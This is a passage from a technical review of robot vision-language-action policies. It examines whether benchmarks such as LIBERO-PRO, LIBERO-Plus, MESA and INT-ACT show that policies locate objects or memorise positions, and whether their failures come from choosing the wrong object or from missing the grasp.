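Adding different tasks helped even less. Wilcox and colleagues added 10 demonstrations of each of 736 other tasks, which roughly doubled the training set, and kept the number of training steps the same. π0 improved from 42.2% to 54.4% on the spatial suite but fell from 11.6% to 8.7% on new categories. π0.5 fell from 62.8% to 59.0% on the ID suite and from 26.4% to 23.0% on new categories. They write that π0.5 showed no statistically significant changes, but their appendix lists both drops as significant.

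The ID drop may only mean that π0.5 had less practice on the tested tasks, since the extra tasks took up part of a fixed amount of training. The experiment therefore shows that replacing some practice with variety brings no consistent gain, but not what would happen if a developer added the variety and trained for longer.

### Switching arms

When a robot has two arms, moving an object can change which arm has to act. Most tasks in the two-armed spatial suite involve picking something up on one side and placing it on the same side or the other. The demonstrations for each task cover three of the four possible combinations of sides, and the test uses the fourth.

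On these 27 pick-and-place tasks, π0.5 averaged 82%, compared with 88% on the ID versions. Eight other tasks reverse the direction of a handover between the two arms. On these, π0.5 fell from 61% to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. On three tasks with a sliding cabinet, the test puts the cabinet on the opposite side from the arm that picks up the object. π0.5 fell from 40% to 10%, and π0-FAST from 35% to 9%.

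Wilcox and colleagues conclude that policies can often transfer reaching and handing over between arms, but not movements that need precise contact with a door or drawer. Three tasks with one type of cabinet are weak evidence about doors and drawers in general. But the drop is far too large to be due to chance, and anyone planning to use a two-armed robot with cabinets should test both sides.

### The combined test that is missing

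No MESA suite puts a new instance in a new position, so MESA does not measure how the two changes interact. The separate results can't show this either, because the objects in the single-arm spatial suite (tomato, water bottle and rolling pin) do not appear as targets in the instance suite.

Wilcox and colleagues have published the training set, the test scenes and the program that generates them, so another team could add the missing test. The team might not need to retrain the policies. The target tomato was always in one half of the table during training, so the team would need only tomato models that are not in the training set. Testing the old and new tomatoes in both halves would complete the two-by-two design for that object. A convincing result would require many more objects, and the team would probably have to generate new demonstrations for them that keep each object in one half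 of the table.

Such a test would still cover mostly pick-and-place in a simulator with a fixed camera. The policy rankings broadly agree with those from real robots, but Wilcox and colleagues have not tested whether the separate effects of position and instance also hold there. Nor have they tested whether the policies would rank the same after training on demonstrations recorded entirely by people.

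## Do policies find the object or remember where it stood?

MESA's demonstrations spread most objects over the whole table, so a policy has to locate its target in the image. LIBERO's usual test nearly repeats the layout of the demonstrations, so a policy can succeed by moving to where the object usually stands, without locating it. This positional shortcut could explain much of the success behind LIBERO scores above 95%.

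### How far a remembered place can take a policy

In LIBERO-Object, the target stands among five other groceries, and the robot has to put it in a basket. Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) list the coordinates of the six starting places in *Is OpenVLA Truly Robust?*. Each is a square 5 cm wide. If a policy always aims for the middle of the square, the gripper is at most 3.5 cm from the object's centre, and about 2 cm on average. The fingers can make up for some of this error as they close around the object, and the wrist camera can help correct the rest.

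In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much policies need the main camera by replacing its images with black frames. Three policies still succeeded in 43%, 44% and 67% of trials with the wrist camera alone. Success fell almost to zero when both cameras' images were black. The policies do use vision, but they can often complete tasks without a view of the whole table. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Object hardly changed when the instruction was empty, so the scene alone must have been enough to identify the task.

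Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give examples of the shortcut from single trials in *LIBERO-PRO*. The robot was instructed to put the salad dressing in the basket. When they put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on empty air where it had stood. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot still fetched the salad dressing. These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

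### What LIBERO-PRO changes

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to measure whether policies find the object or remember where it stood. It makes five kinds of change to the LIBERO tasks: the objects' appearance (colour, texture or size), their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself, and the surroundings. They ran 50 trials per task.

The table below shows results from the benchmark's public leaderboard, averaged over the four suites. The figures come from *RageVLA* by Singh and Kanjilal (2026), who work at the company ragento.ai and also examined the benchmark's code.

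| Policy | New appearance | New wording | New positions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 91% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| NORA | 71% | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| MolmoAct | 76% | 86% | 2% | 2% |
| X-VLA | 79% | 97% | 1% | 7% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 21% | 1% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the policies have memorised action sequences and layouts and do not understand the tasks. They call the high scores in the first two columns illusory, because a policy can pass both tests by repeating its training motion. The same problem affects instance shift, because a policy does not need to recognise anything to handle a recoloured bottle in the old place.

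The wording and task columns also have a technical problem. LIBERO-PRO stores the rewritten instruction inside the task file, but the usual software takes the instruction from the file's name, which stays the same. The policy therefore receives the old instruction, so the wording test is identical to the ordinary LIBERO test, and the task test checks for a goal the policy was never given. Singh and Kanjilal could not establish which leaderboard entries this affects. They cite a re-evaluation, posted in the project's online discussion, in which π0.5's score on new tasks rose from 4% to 26% once it received the right instruction.

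This does not affect the position test, because the instruction stays the same. In the same re-evaluation, π0.5 succeeded in 27% of the trials with new positions, compared with 21% on the leaderboard.

### A few centimetres or half a table

In the leaderboard's position test, two to four objects trade places. LIBERO-PRO also has a graded test for LIBERO-Object that moves only the target, by a set distance. Zhou and colleagues report that success rates fell to zero beyond 0.2 "units" for OpenVLA and π0 and beyond 0.4 for π0.5, but they don't define the unit. Singh and Kanjilal worked out from the files that 0.1 units is 7 cm, which puts the limits at 14 cm and 28 cm.

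They then ran the official LIBERO version of π0.5 on the graded test, with 200 trials for each distance and direction:

| Distance moved | Success along one side of the table | Success along the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 100% | 100% |
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 61% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 19% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 7% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% |

π0.5 succeeded in most trials when the object was 14 cm from its trained position, so it must locate the object to some extent. A policy that only replayed a motion would fail after perhaps 5 cm, once the object was out of the gripper's reach at the old position. But π0.5's ability to locate the object weakens with distance from the trained position, whereas a policy that located it reliably would do about equally well anywhere the arm could reach. "Memorisation" describes OpenVLA better than it describes π0.5.

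In the last row (35 cm), half of the trials in each direction are impossible, for example because the object is out of reach or the basket is no longer on the table. π0.5 also failed all the possible trials.

After a swap, π0.5 succeeded in 19.5% of trials. By Pang and colleagues' coordinates, the six places in LIBERO-Object are 11 to 38 cm apart, and only one pair is within 14 cm. We would expect a score of roughly 20% from the distance alone, so the result does not show that the wrong object in the old place attracts the policy.

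### OpenVLA's two places

Pang and colleagues tested the official LIBERO-Object version of OpenVLA with the target object in different places. They first swapped the target with each of the five other groceries. Then they removed the other groceries and put the target in each of the six usual places, and finally in four new ones. They ran ten trials per task and place.

OpenVLA succeeded only when the target was in one of the two places where it had stood during training, and even there in no more than half of the trials. The arm went straight to one of these two places, apparently at random, and did not correct itself if the object was somewhere else. Removing the other groceries made almost no difference. The policy failed even at a new place about 7 cm from a trained one, measured between their centres. Zero successes in ten trials at one place is compatible with a true success rate of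 up to 28%, but the same result at eight places in every task is not compatible with a rate that high.

The 50% ceiling is harder to interpret. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a later benchmark with 22 kinds of fixed change, OpenVLA reaches 88% on LIBERO-Object under some of the milder changes. A policy that picked one of two places at random could not do that. Pang and colleagues had switched off LIBERO's saved starting scenes, which slightly shifted the objects, the basket and the arm. In the ordinary test, some detail of the saved scene may indicate which of the two places is right. If so, the shift partly caused the random choice, and OpenVLA is even more sensitive to details of the scene than Pang and colleagues conclude.

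### Scores in 2026

Developers now report position scores well above zero. The table gives results for LIBERO-PRO's swaps from the leaderboard and three papers: *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026), *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026).

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
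| OpenVLA-OFT (tested by Wu and colleagues) | 14% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| π0.5 (leaderboard) | 20% | 17% | 38% | 8% | 21% |
| π0.5 (tested by Wu and colleagues) | 53% | 19% | 29% | 6% | 27% |
| APT | 62% | 24% | 10% | 12% | 27% |
| Continuous Reasoning | 51% | 55% | 36% | 16% | 39% |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 54% | 58% | 37% | 20% | 42% |

The results for APT, Continuous Reasoning and Video Prediction Policy 2 come from the policies' own developers, and nobody has yet published an independent check. Scores can also depend heavily on the set-up. In the two rows for π0.5, the same policy scored 20% on LIBERO-Spatial in one evaluation and 53% in the other, a gap larger than most of the improvements that developers report.

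A policy can fail after a swap without going to the old place. APT scored only 10% on LIBERO-Goal, but Xu and colleagues write that it usually chose the right object there and had trouble avoiding obstacles.

More than one design has this weakness. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes the same pattern of failures in π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7. In *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026), a policy scored 93% with new wording and 72% with new appearance, but 18% with new positions.

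### Why LIBERO-Plus gives higher scores

Fei and colleagues built LIBERO-Plus from the same 40 tasks, and the same policies do far better on it. The last column below combines the leaderboard with Wu and colleagues' result for OpenVLA-OFT.

| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, overall | LIBERO-Plus, object layout | LIBERO-PRO, positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 0% |
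| NORA | 87.9% | 39.0% | 62.1% | 0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 53.6% | 68.9% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% | 74.2% | 6% |

LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 variants of the tasks, covering seven types of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, wording, lighting, background and image noise. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidates and removed those that all or most of their policies solved. Removing these made the benchmark harder, so the filtering can't explain the higher scores.

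Whether the target moves can explain the results on the layout variants. Some of these variants add new objects and leave the target where it was. The others shift or turn the target at random but keep any relations that the instruction mentions, such as "next to the cookie box". Fei and colleagues do not report how far the target moves. They found that π0 and several other policies performed only slightly worse when they added objects, but much worse when they moved the target. They also conclude that policies remember positions.

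π0's layout score nevertheless implies that it coped with many of the moved targets. If the two kinds of layout variant are about equally common, π0 must have solved at least 38% of those with a moved target, even if it never failed with added objects. It solved none of LIBERO-PRO's swaps, so the displacements in LIBERO-Plus are probably much smaller.

The overall score is even less informative, because layout accounts for only 1,525 of the variants, or 15%. A policy that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 85%. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 80.0% overall for the ABot-M0 policy, which scored 96.8% on ordinary LIBERO. Its results by type ranged from 61% with a new starting pose for the arm to 95% with new lighting, and it scored 79% on layout. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports 79.5% overall. Neither overall score shows what the policy would do after a swap.

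LIBERO-PRO's total score can also hide complete failure on some tests. OpenVLA's total is 52%, although it solved none of the position or task tests. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 54% across 22 changes on LIBERO-Object, but almost none of the individual scores were near that average. It scored 20% or less under nine of the changes and more than 90% under nine others.

### Two changes in the same trial

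Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT under pairs of changes, recording success rates over 2,000 trials. It succeeded in 72% of trials when only the layout changed. The table compares its results when the layout and one other factor changed with the two predictions introduced for the two-by-two design. Both predictions start from its 97.1% success rate on ordinary LIBERO.

| Second change | Alone | With new layout | Multiplicative prediction | Additive prediction |
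|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 86% | 57% | 63% | 60% |
| Lighting | 82% | 57% | 61% | 57% |
| Image noise | 72% | 45% | 53% | 46% |
| Camera viewpoint | 57% | 36% | 42% | 32% |
| Arm's starting pose | 39% | 24% | 29% | 14% |

Fei and colleagues conclude that changes make each other worse. Their measure is a covariance among successful trials, and a little algebra shows that it is negative exactly when

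s(both) · s(ID) < s(first) · s(second)

This is the multiplicative baseline, and all five results are below it. Against the additive baseline, the combined result is slightly worse for background and noise, about equal for lighting, and better for the camera and the arm's pose. The finding therefore depends on the choice of baseline. By the paper's significance test, the result for layout and lighting together could be due to chance.

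None of these pairs replaces the target with a new instance, so the experiment does not fill the gap that MESA left. LIBERO-PRO's software can combine a new appearance with a new position, but its leaderboard reports tests that change one factor at a time.

### What a score of zero can show

OpenVLA, π0 and NORA all scored zero on all of LIBERO-PRO's position tests. More trials would not help rank them, because 500 trials without a success already limit the true success rate to less than 0.8%. Yet π0 succeeded more than twice as often as OpenVLA on LIBERO-Plus's layout variants. A test that every policy fails can't detect such differences or show a developer whether a change to the policy helped a little. The graded test is more useful here because it can measure the distance at which each policy starts to fail.

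A second objection is that the zeros partly reflect narrow training data, since imitation learning does not require a policy to locate an object that hardly ever moves. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with skills. They trained π0.5 on a real robot to rotate a carrot and to move a banana backwards. It did both almost perfectly but could not rotate the banana. The team mainly blames the policy's design, which processes images, words and the arm's state as a single sequence. They argue that, with few demonstrations, this design tends to make the policy tie each skill to one object, and that adding data and parameters alone is not a practical solution.

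LIBERO-Plus supports the objection about narrow data more directly. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied trajectories. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% with new camera viewpoints, but only from 69% to 78% with new layouts. The extra data included new viewpoints and added objects but no moved targets. It also included no new starting poses for the arm, and the policy still failed in 70% of trials with such poses.

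π0's zero is therefore a result for π0 after fine-tuning on LIBERO, not for π0 in general. In MESA, where the demonstrations covered the whole table, it kept about two thirds of its successes when the target moved to the other half. But the objection doesn't make the zero harmless. π0's extensive robot pretraining did not stop it from learning the shortcut. A laboratory that records all its demonstrations with the sponge in one spot should expect the same.

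### Training with objects everywhere

Singh and Kanjilal tried to remove the shortcut by moving the objects and furniture in LIBERO's demonstrations to random places and adjusting the gripper's path with the formula MimicGen uses. They kept only the trajectories that still completed the task in simulation, which left 132,610 for training. In most of them, an object could be anywhere within the arm's reach.

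RageVLA also changes what the action network receives. A separate network finds the objects in the main camera image and lists each object's type, position and orientation. Its typical error is less than 3 mm. The action network receives this list along with information from the wrist camera and short numerical summaries of the image and the instruction. The complete policy has 0.21 billion parameters, about a sixteenth as many as π0.5.

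On LIBERO-PRO's swaps, RageVLA averaged 59%, compared with 21% for π0.5 on the leaderboard. Most of the lead came from LIBERO-Object (94%) and LIBERO-Long (51%). On LIBERO-Goal it scored 36%, slightly below π0.5. In the graded test, it succeeded in 87% of trials with the object moved 28 cm in one direction, but only 50% in the other. These results come from a single training run, and Singh and Kanjilal copied all the competing scores except those for π0.5 on LIBERO-Object.

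RageVLA was tested with one input at a time removed or falsified, without retraining, to see which inputs it relies on. Each result comes from 200 trials on LIBERO-Object.

| Input to the action network | Original layout | Swapped layout |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| No object list | 96.5% | 69% |
| No wrist-camera information | 94% | 78% |
| Each object given another's position | 21.5% | 3% |

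The last row is strong evidence that RageVLA does not replay a motion. The objects were in their original layout, where a replayed motion would have worked, and the camera images were correct, but the arm followed the false positions. More surprisingly, the second row shows that RageVLA still succeeded in 69% of the swapped trials without the object list, compared with 19.5% for the complete π0.5. This suggests that much of RageVLA's success came from its varied training data, although the two policies also process images differently.

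RageVLA's and π0.5's scores measure slightly different abilities. RageVLA gets object positions from the camera image, so the complete system does find the object. But Singh and Kanjilal trained its object finder on exact positions from the simulator, with a known camera position and only LIBERO's types of object. π0.5 has to learn both how to find objects and how to move using only the demonstrations. On a real robot, the exact positions and the camera calibration would have to come from another source. RageVLA also did worse than π0.5 when the objects looked different (72% against 96%), and its object finder has no entry for an object of a new type.

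The position test is also close to an in-distribution test for RageVLA, whereas the swaps are a spatial shift for π0.5. Singh and Kanjilal point out that their random placement of objects could have produced the swapped layouts. RageVLA's result shows that a small policy can learn to reach for an object in any position if its training data covered those positions.

Training π0.5 on the 132,610 varied trajectories and training RageVLA on the original LIBERO demonstrations would separate the effect of the data from that of the object list, but Singh and Kanjilal ran neither experiment. Results on MESA give a hint about the first, since π0.5 had no list of positions there and still lost only about 4 points when the target moved to the other half of the table.

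## Do policies fail at choosing the object or at grasping it?

A robot that ends a trial without the sponge may have gone to the wrong object, or it may have reached the sponge and failed to pick it up. For a task that consists only of picking something up, the success rate s is the product of two rates:

s = c · g

If a robot's gripper goes to the correct object in 95% of trials and grasps it in 80% of those, the robot succeeds in 76% of trials. Success would fall to about 48% if the gripper went to the correct object in only 60% of trials, or if it instead grasped the object in only 50% of the trials where it went to the correct one. An engineer therefore can't tell from the success rate alone whether the robot needs demonstrations that teach it to follow the instruction or more practice at grasping.

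Two studies of VLA policies reached opposite conclusions about which rate is to blame.

### The placement ladder

In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) attribute policies' failures to choosing the wrong object. They placed an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker in front of a simulated Franka arm and instructed it to grasp one of them.

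They varied how widely the objects could be placed. In the easiest setting, each object stays within its own 4 × 6 cm region, about as much freedom as LIBERO allows. The next two settings enlarge the regions to 8 × 12 cm and 12 × 16 cm. In the hardest setting, any object can be anywhere in a 35 × 50 cm workspace. They trained a separate policy for each setting, so all of these tests are in-distribution.

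Emukpere and colleagues used three measures:

- Success means that the robot has grasped the named object at the end of the trial.
- "Grasp anything" means that it grasped at least one object, right or wrong, at some point.
- "Reach" means that the gripper ends within 5 cm of the named object.

Each row below gives the results of 100 trials. The last column divides success by reach, which gives a rough estimate of g.

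| Policy and placement | Success | Grasp anything | Reach | Success / reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| SmolVLA, 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% | 40% |
| SmolVLA, 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% | 41% |
| SmolVLA, whole workspace | 2% | 12% | 4% | 2 of 4 trials |
| π0.5, 12 × 16 cm | 10% | 11% | 60% | 17% |
| π0.5, whole workspace | 4% | 13% | 11% | 4 of 11 trials |

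The amount of training data also differs between settings. The policies in the table learned from 500 demonstrations for the 8 × 12 cm regions, 1,000 for the 12 × 16 cm regions and 10,000 for the whole workspace.

### Does the grasping skill survive?

SmolVLA's "grasp anything" rate fell from 98% to 12%, almost in step with its success rate, and the gap between the two was 8 to 11 points in every setting. Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep much of their grasping skill but increasingly fail to select the named object. If so, the "grasp anything" rate should have stayed high while success fell.

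Even that gap could come from dropping the right object rather than grasping the wrong one. When only one object was on the table, SmolVLA grasped it at some point in 24% of trials but was holding it at the end in only 15%. The 9-point difference must come from the robot dropping the object or letting it slip.

In the two middle settings, the main problem was grasping. SmolVLA's gripper ended near the named object in at least 93% of trials but held it in only about 40%. The policy must have used the camera images to get close, rather than just remembering the regions. An arm that always went to the middle of a 12 × 16 cm region would end within 5 cm of the object in at most about half of the trials, and SmolVLA did so in all of them. However, its positioning wasn't precise enough to grasp reliably.

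When objects could be anywhere in the workspace, SmolVLA no longer found them. It reached the named object in 4% of trials, about as often as an arm that stopped at a random point would, since a circle with a radius of 5 cm covers about 4.5% of the workspace. A policy that located all five objects and went to one at random would reach the named one in about 20% of trials. SmolVLA's failure therefore looks more like not locating any object than like choosing the wrong one. This fits the team's observation that the arm usually moved smoothly to a seemingly arbitrary spot.

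The results with fewer objects support the team's conclusion better. With one object anywhere in the workspace, SmolVLA reached it in 38% of trials and succeeded in 15%. With two objects, it reached the named one in 4% and succeeded in 2%. Having to choose makes the task much harder to learn. But choosing at random between two objects would only halve the rates, so the second object must also have made SmolVLA worse at locating either one. Even with only one object, the gripper ended away from it in 62% of trials.

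### Would more data or a better-trained policy help?

Training on ten times as many demonstrations did not help SmolVLA when the objects could be anywhere. Its success rate was 2% with 10,000 demonstrations and 1% with 100,000, and it reached the named object in 4% of trials both times. π0.5's success rate rose from 4% to 6%, and the share of trials in which it reached the object rose from 11% to 16%, but differences this small could be due to chance.

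The policies may not have had enough training to benefit from the extra data. The default was 30,000 training steps with 128 examples each, or 3.8 million examples. The larger dataset has about 5 million, since each 2.5-second demonstration has 50 time steps. If the team kept the default, training did not cover the whole dataset even once. The experiment would then show only that more variety does not help without more training.

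π0.5 had a further handicap. Emukpere and colleagues froze its vision encoder, the part that processes the images, and trained only the action expert. The policy therefore could not adapt its vision to this simulator. In MESA, π0.5 succeeded in 63% of in-distribution trials, although the objects there could stand anywhere in an even larger area. Varied positions alone therefore don't defeat π0.5, and its 4% to 6% here probably says more about this particular training set-up.

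### Known objects in regions they never occupied

Emukpere and colleagues found much stronger evidence of a selection failure when they held out object-region pairs. They went back to the five small 4 × 6 cm regions, trained SmolVLA with each object in three of them, and tested each object in the other two. SmolVLA had seen every object in training, and the arm had learned to reach all five regions.

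| Object and region | Success | Grasp anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| Never paired in training | 0% | 31% | 2% |

With familiar pairs, SmolVLA reached the named object every time. A policy that guessed among the three familiar regions would be right about a third of the time, so SmolVLA must have used the images to find the object. With new pairs, it almost never went to the named object, though it still grasped something in 31% of trials. It probably went to a region where the named object had stood during training and sometimes picked up whatever was there.

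The regions were equally small in both tests, so precision can't explain this drop. With familiar pairs, the gripper ended near the right object in all 100 trials but held it in only 44, and precision does explain those failures.

In one experiment, real robots showed a similar selection failure even though no objects were moved. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept the scene the same and changed the instruction to name another visible, reachable object. They recorded which object the robot committed to approaching and whether it completed the task.

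| Test | Went to the named object | Went to the original object | Completed the task with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 13% | 87% | 70% |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 1% | 97% | 91% |
| π0.5, real robot | 11% | 81% | 74% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4% | 94% | 91% |

In the real-robot trials where π0.5 went to the original object instead of the requested one, it completed the task about 92% of the time. It could still perform the skill but applied it to the wrong object.

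Jiang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the policies' internal signals that could identify the newly named object with high accuracy. The policies had therefore encoded which object was named, but that information rarely determined where the arm went.

### INT-ACT finds the opposite

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, concluded that policies usually choose the right object to pick up but fail to carry out the task. Their benchmark, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. Four come from an earlier benchmark, SimplerEnv, and the rest add new objects, harder instructions or distractors.

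They count a policy's intention as correct if the gripper comes within 5 cm of the right object at any moment in the trial. They also record whether it grasps that object and whether it completes the task. Each task has 24 starting scenes, which they ran three times. These are the results for π0 after fine-tuning on BridgeV2, a large robot dataset:

| Tasks | Correct intention | Correct grasp | Success |
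|---|---|---|---|
| Original four | 99% | 78% | 48% |
| New object to pick up | 94% | 64% | 49% |
| New destination | 100% | 66% | 24% |
| Both new | 85% | 57% | 22% |
| Added distractors | 83% | 61% | 25% |
| Distractors and an indirect description | 39% | 17% | 11% |

Two other policies show a similar gap between intention and success. Averaged over all tasks, Magma had the correct intention in 85% of trials and succeeded in 22%. A version of π0 without robot pretraining had the correct intention in 90% and succeeded in 49%. SpatialVLA is a partial exception, because its rate of correct intentions fell from 100% on the original tasks to 18% when both the object and the destination were new.

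New conditions can't be the only cause of the gap between intention and success. On the original four tasks, π0's success rate was already 51 points below its intention rate, with about 21 points lost before the grasp and 30 after it. Its overall success rate did not fall when it had to pick up new objects, although the tasks are not fully matched. On the plate task, which is matched, π0 succeeded in 36% of trials with the carrot, 74% with a Coke can and 31% with a carton of orange juice. BridgeV2 contains carrots but no Coke cans, so how easy the object was to handle mattered more than whether it was new.

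Changing the destination also affected the grasp. π0 grasped the Coke can in 90% of trials when the destination was a plate but in only 57% when it was a ramekin, although the can and the required grasp were the same. A low grasp rate can therefore result from how the policy responds to the rest of the scene rather than from poor motor skill.

The intention measure is also generous. It counts a gripper that passes near the right object on its way elsewhere, whereas the reach measure of Emukpere and colleagues uses only the gripper's final position. The original scenes contain only the object to pick up and its destination, so even a policy that ignores the instruction can score nearly 100% on them.

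INT-ACT tested π0 but none of its successors, although Physical Intelligence had announced π0.5 two months before the paper came out. Ai and colleagues included language following in their tests of π0.7. One of π0.7's failures looks more like a problem of knowing what to do than of movement. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, π0.7 could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer without guidance but managed it when a person gave it step-by-step instructions.

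### How both findings can be right

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how many objects the robot could plausibly go to. INT-ACT's simplest scenes contain almost no other objects to choose, so failures can only occur later in the task. When Fang and colleagues asked for "rabbit's favorite vegetable" and added a toy bunny and an eggplant next to the carrot, the robot moved the wrong object much more often. When they put an orange next to the orange juice, all the policies often made errors.

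*InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark with deliberately similar distractors, shows the same thing for π0.5. In one test with familiar kinds of object, the policy failed to reach the right object in 18 trials. In most of these, it lifted a distractor instead, often one with the right colour or shape.

The training data determine whether a policy has to learn to choose between objects. After training on LIBERO-Object scenes with one target each, π0.5 went to the wrong object in 87% of trials. In MESA, where every training scene allowed several plausible tasks, its language-following rate was 88% on the in-distribution suite. The comparison is loose because, in the LIBERO-Object test, Jiang and colleagues gave instructions that had never been paired with those scenes in training. Still, the contrast suggests that policies fail to follow instructions largely because they were fine-tuned on scenes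 where the instruction was unnecessary.

The precision a task requires also matters, since a policy that can get within 5 cm of a mug may still miss the handle. Two sets of results also suggest that precision matters. Misplaced grippers were the most common problem on the ALOHA robot. In the real-robot tests in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), every policy had many execution failures, while π0.5 had the fewest failures of understanding. However, the execution category includes getting stuck in a repeated movement, which could also happen because a policy has not found its target.

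The kind of failure a study finds can depend on what it tests. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) gave policies instructions in several languages and sorted 100 failures by the first step that went irrecoverably wrong. More than half went wrong on the way to the target and 18 at the grasp. We would expect this when only the language changes. Xu and colleagues, who tested policies on chains of tasks, attribute all 20 of π0.5's failures to language. In 12 of them, the policy did the wrong subtask or switched at the wrong time, and in the other 8 it had trouble identifying the target. We can't infer from either result how often a policy would choose the wrong object after someone moves an object to a new position.

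When an object has been moved, a policy is most likely to fail at choosing it if the demonstrations always had it in the same few places. If the demonstrations had it in positions across the table, the remaining failures are more likely to be missed grasps. A new object of the same type can cause either kind of failure, but a test without similar objects nearby will mostly detect missed grasps.

### Finding the step where a task breaks

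Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboCasa-Shift*, developed a more careful test of what a shift changes in longer household tasks. They paired each shifted trial with an unshifted one that had the same instruction, objects, starting state and time limit. Both trials also used the same random seed for the policy, because otherwise its actions could differ even in identical scenes.

A program called StageTracker then divides the task into ordered subgoals. For soaking a pan, the subgoals are that the pan is in the sink, the sponge is in the sink and the water is running. The simulator checks after every step whether the robot has reached the current subgoal. If the trial fails, the first unfinished subgoal shows how far the robot got.

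Wang and colleagues tested GR00T N1.5 on four tasks in 1,040 trials. They changed the lighting, camera angle, image sharpness or the robot's starting position, but did not move or replace individual objects. Shifting and turning the robot is the change most like moving the objects, since it changes where everything is relative to the arm. As these displacements grew, the success rate fell from 74% to 66%, then 59%, then 48%.

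At the largest displacement, 24 of the 80 pairs went from success to failure, and a third of those failures came before the first subgoal. With the strongest blur, the robot failed all 80 trials, and all 59 new failures came before the first subgoal.

Conditions with similar success rates can produce different failures. A moderate camera rotation and a mild blur both lowered the success rate by 19 points, but 4 of the 21 new failures (19%) came before the first subgoal with the rotation, compared with 8 of 22 (36%) with the blur. With so few failures, this difference could be chance. Pairing also makes it possible to see changes that cancel out. A slight camera rotation left the success rate unchanged, but four of the 80 pairs changed from success to failure and four from failure to success.

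The results cover only one policy because the other two that Wang and colleagues tried, SmolVLA and π0, succeeded in just 1 and 2 of 40 unshifted trials, too few to measure any further loss. The subgoals are also too coarse to show whether the policy fails at choosing the object or at grasping it. If the pan never reaches the sink, the robot may have gone to the wrong object, missed the handle or dropped the pan on the way.

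### A measurement that separates the causes

Recording which object the gripper touches first, and whether it then picks that object up, distinguishes failures of choosing from failures of grasping. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) uses two similar measures. Contact rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the named object at any time, and pick success rate is the share in which the robot lifts that object and holds it steadily. The tests use minimal pairs, which are two instructions for the same scene with the same random seed. If the instructions name different objects but the robot goes to the same one both times, the scene is determining the target.

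The first object touched is a better measure of selection than any contact, because an arm can brush against the right object on its way to the wrong one. A tester should also count trials in which the grasp fails, which MESA's language-following rate excludes. The distractor grasp rate in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes these trials, since it is the share of all grasp attempts directed at invalid objects. If the gripper closes a centimetre above an object, it touches nothing, so the tester also needs the gripper's distance from each object when it closes.

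To find out what a shift does, the tester would record c and g in all four cells of the two-by-two design, with the same distractors in each. Two control tests would help interpret a drop:

- Remove the distractors. If the robot now goes to the moved sponge, it can locate the sponge, and the problem was choosing between objects. If it still goes elsewhere, it has not located the sponge.
- Start the gripper directly above the correct object. If the robot still fails to pick it up, the problem is the grasp.

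The second control also corrects a bias in g, which is normally measured only on trials in which the gripper reached the correct object. Those trials may be the easier scenes. Measuring g also takes more trials, because only those that reach the correct object count. Estimating g to within 10 points requires about 100 such trials, so a policy with c = 60% would need about 167 trials in that cell.

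None of these studies includes this full set of tests with moved and replaced objects. The tests would not require a simulator, because a person can watch a video of each trial and identify which object the robot touches first.

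## Can simulated tests stand in for real ones?

Fully testing a policy on moved and replaced objects takes hundreds of real trials. A simulator can run thousands without anyone resetting the objects by hand, but the results are useful only if they predict the real robot's performance. They could predict which policy is best, how often a policy succeeds, or how much its success rate drops when someone moves or replaces an object.

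Suppose a laboratory tests two policies both ways and gets these success rates:

| Policy and test | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A, ID | 80% | 60% |
| A, new positions | 50% | 50% |
| B, ID | 60% | 40% |
| B, new positions | 40% | 20% |

The simulator correctly ranks A ahead of B in both tests, but three of its four success rates are 20 points too low. It also underestimates how much A's performance drops when objects are in new positions. The change lowers A's success rate by 10 points in the simulator and 30 on the real robot, while B's falls by 20 points in both.

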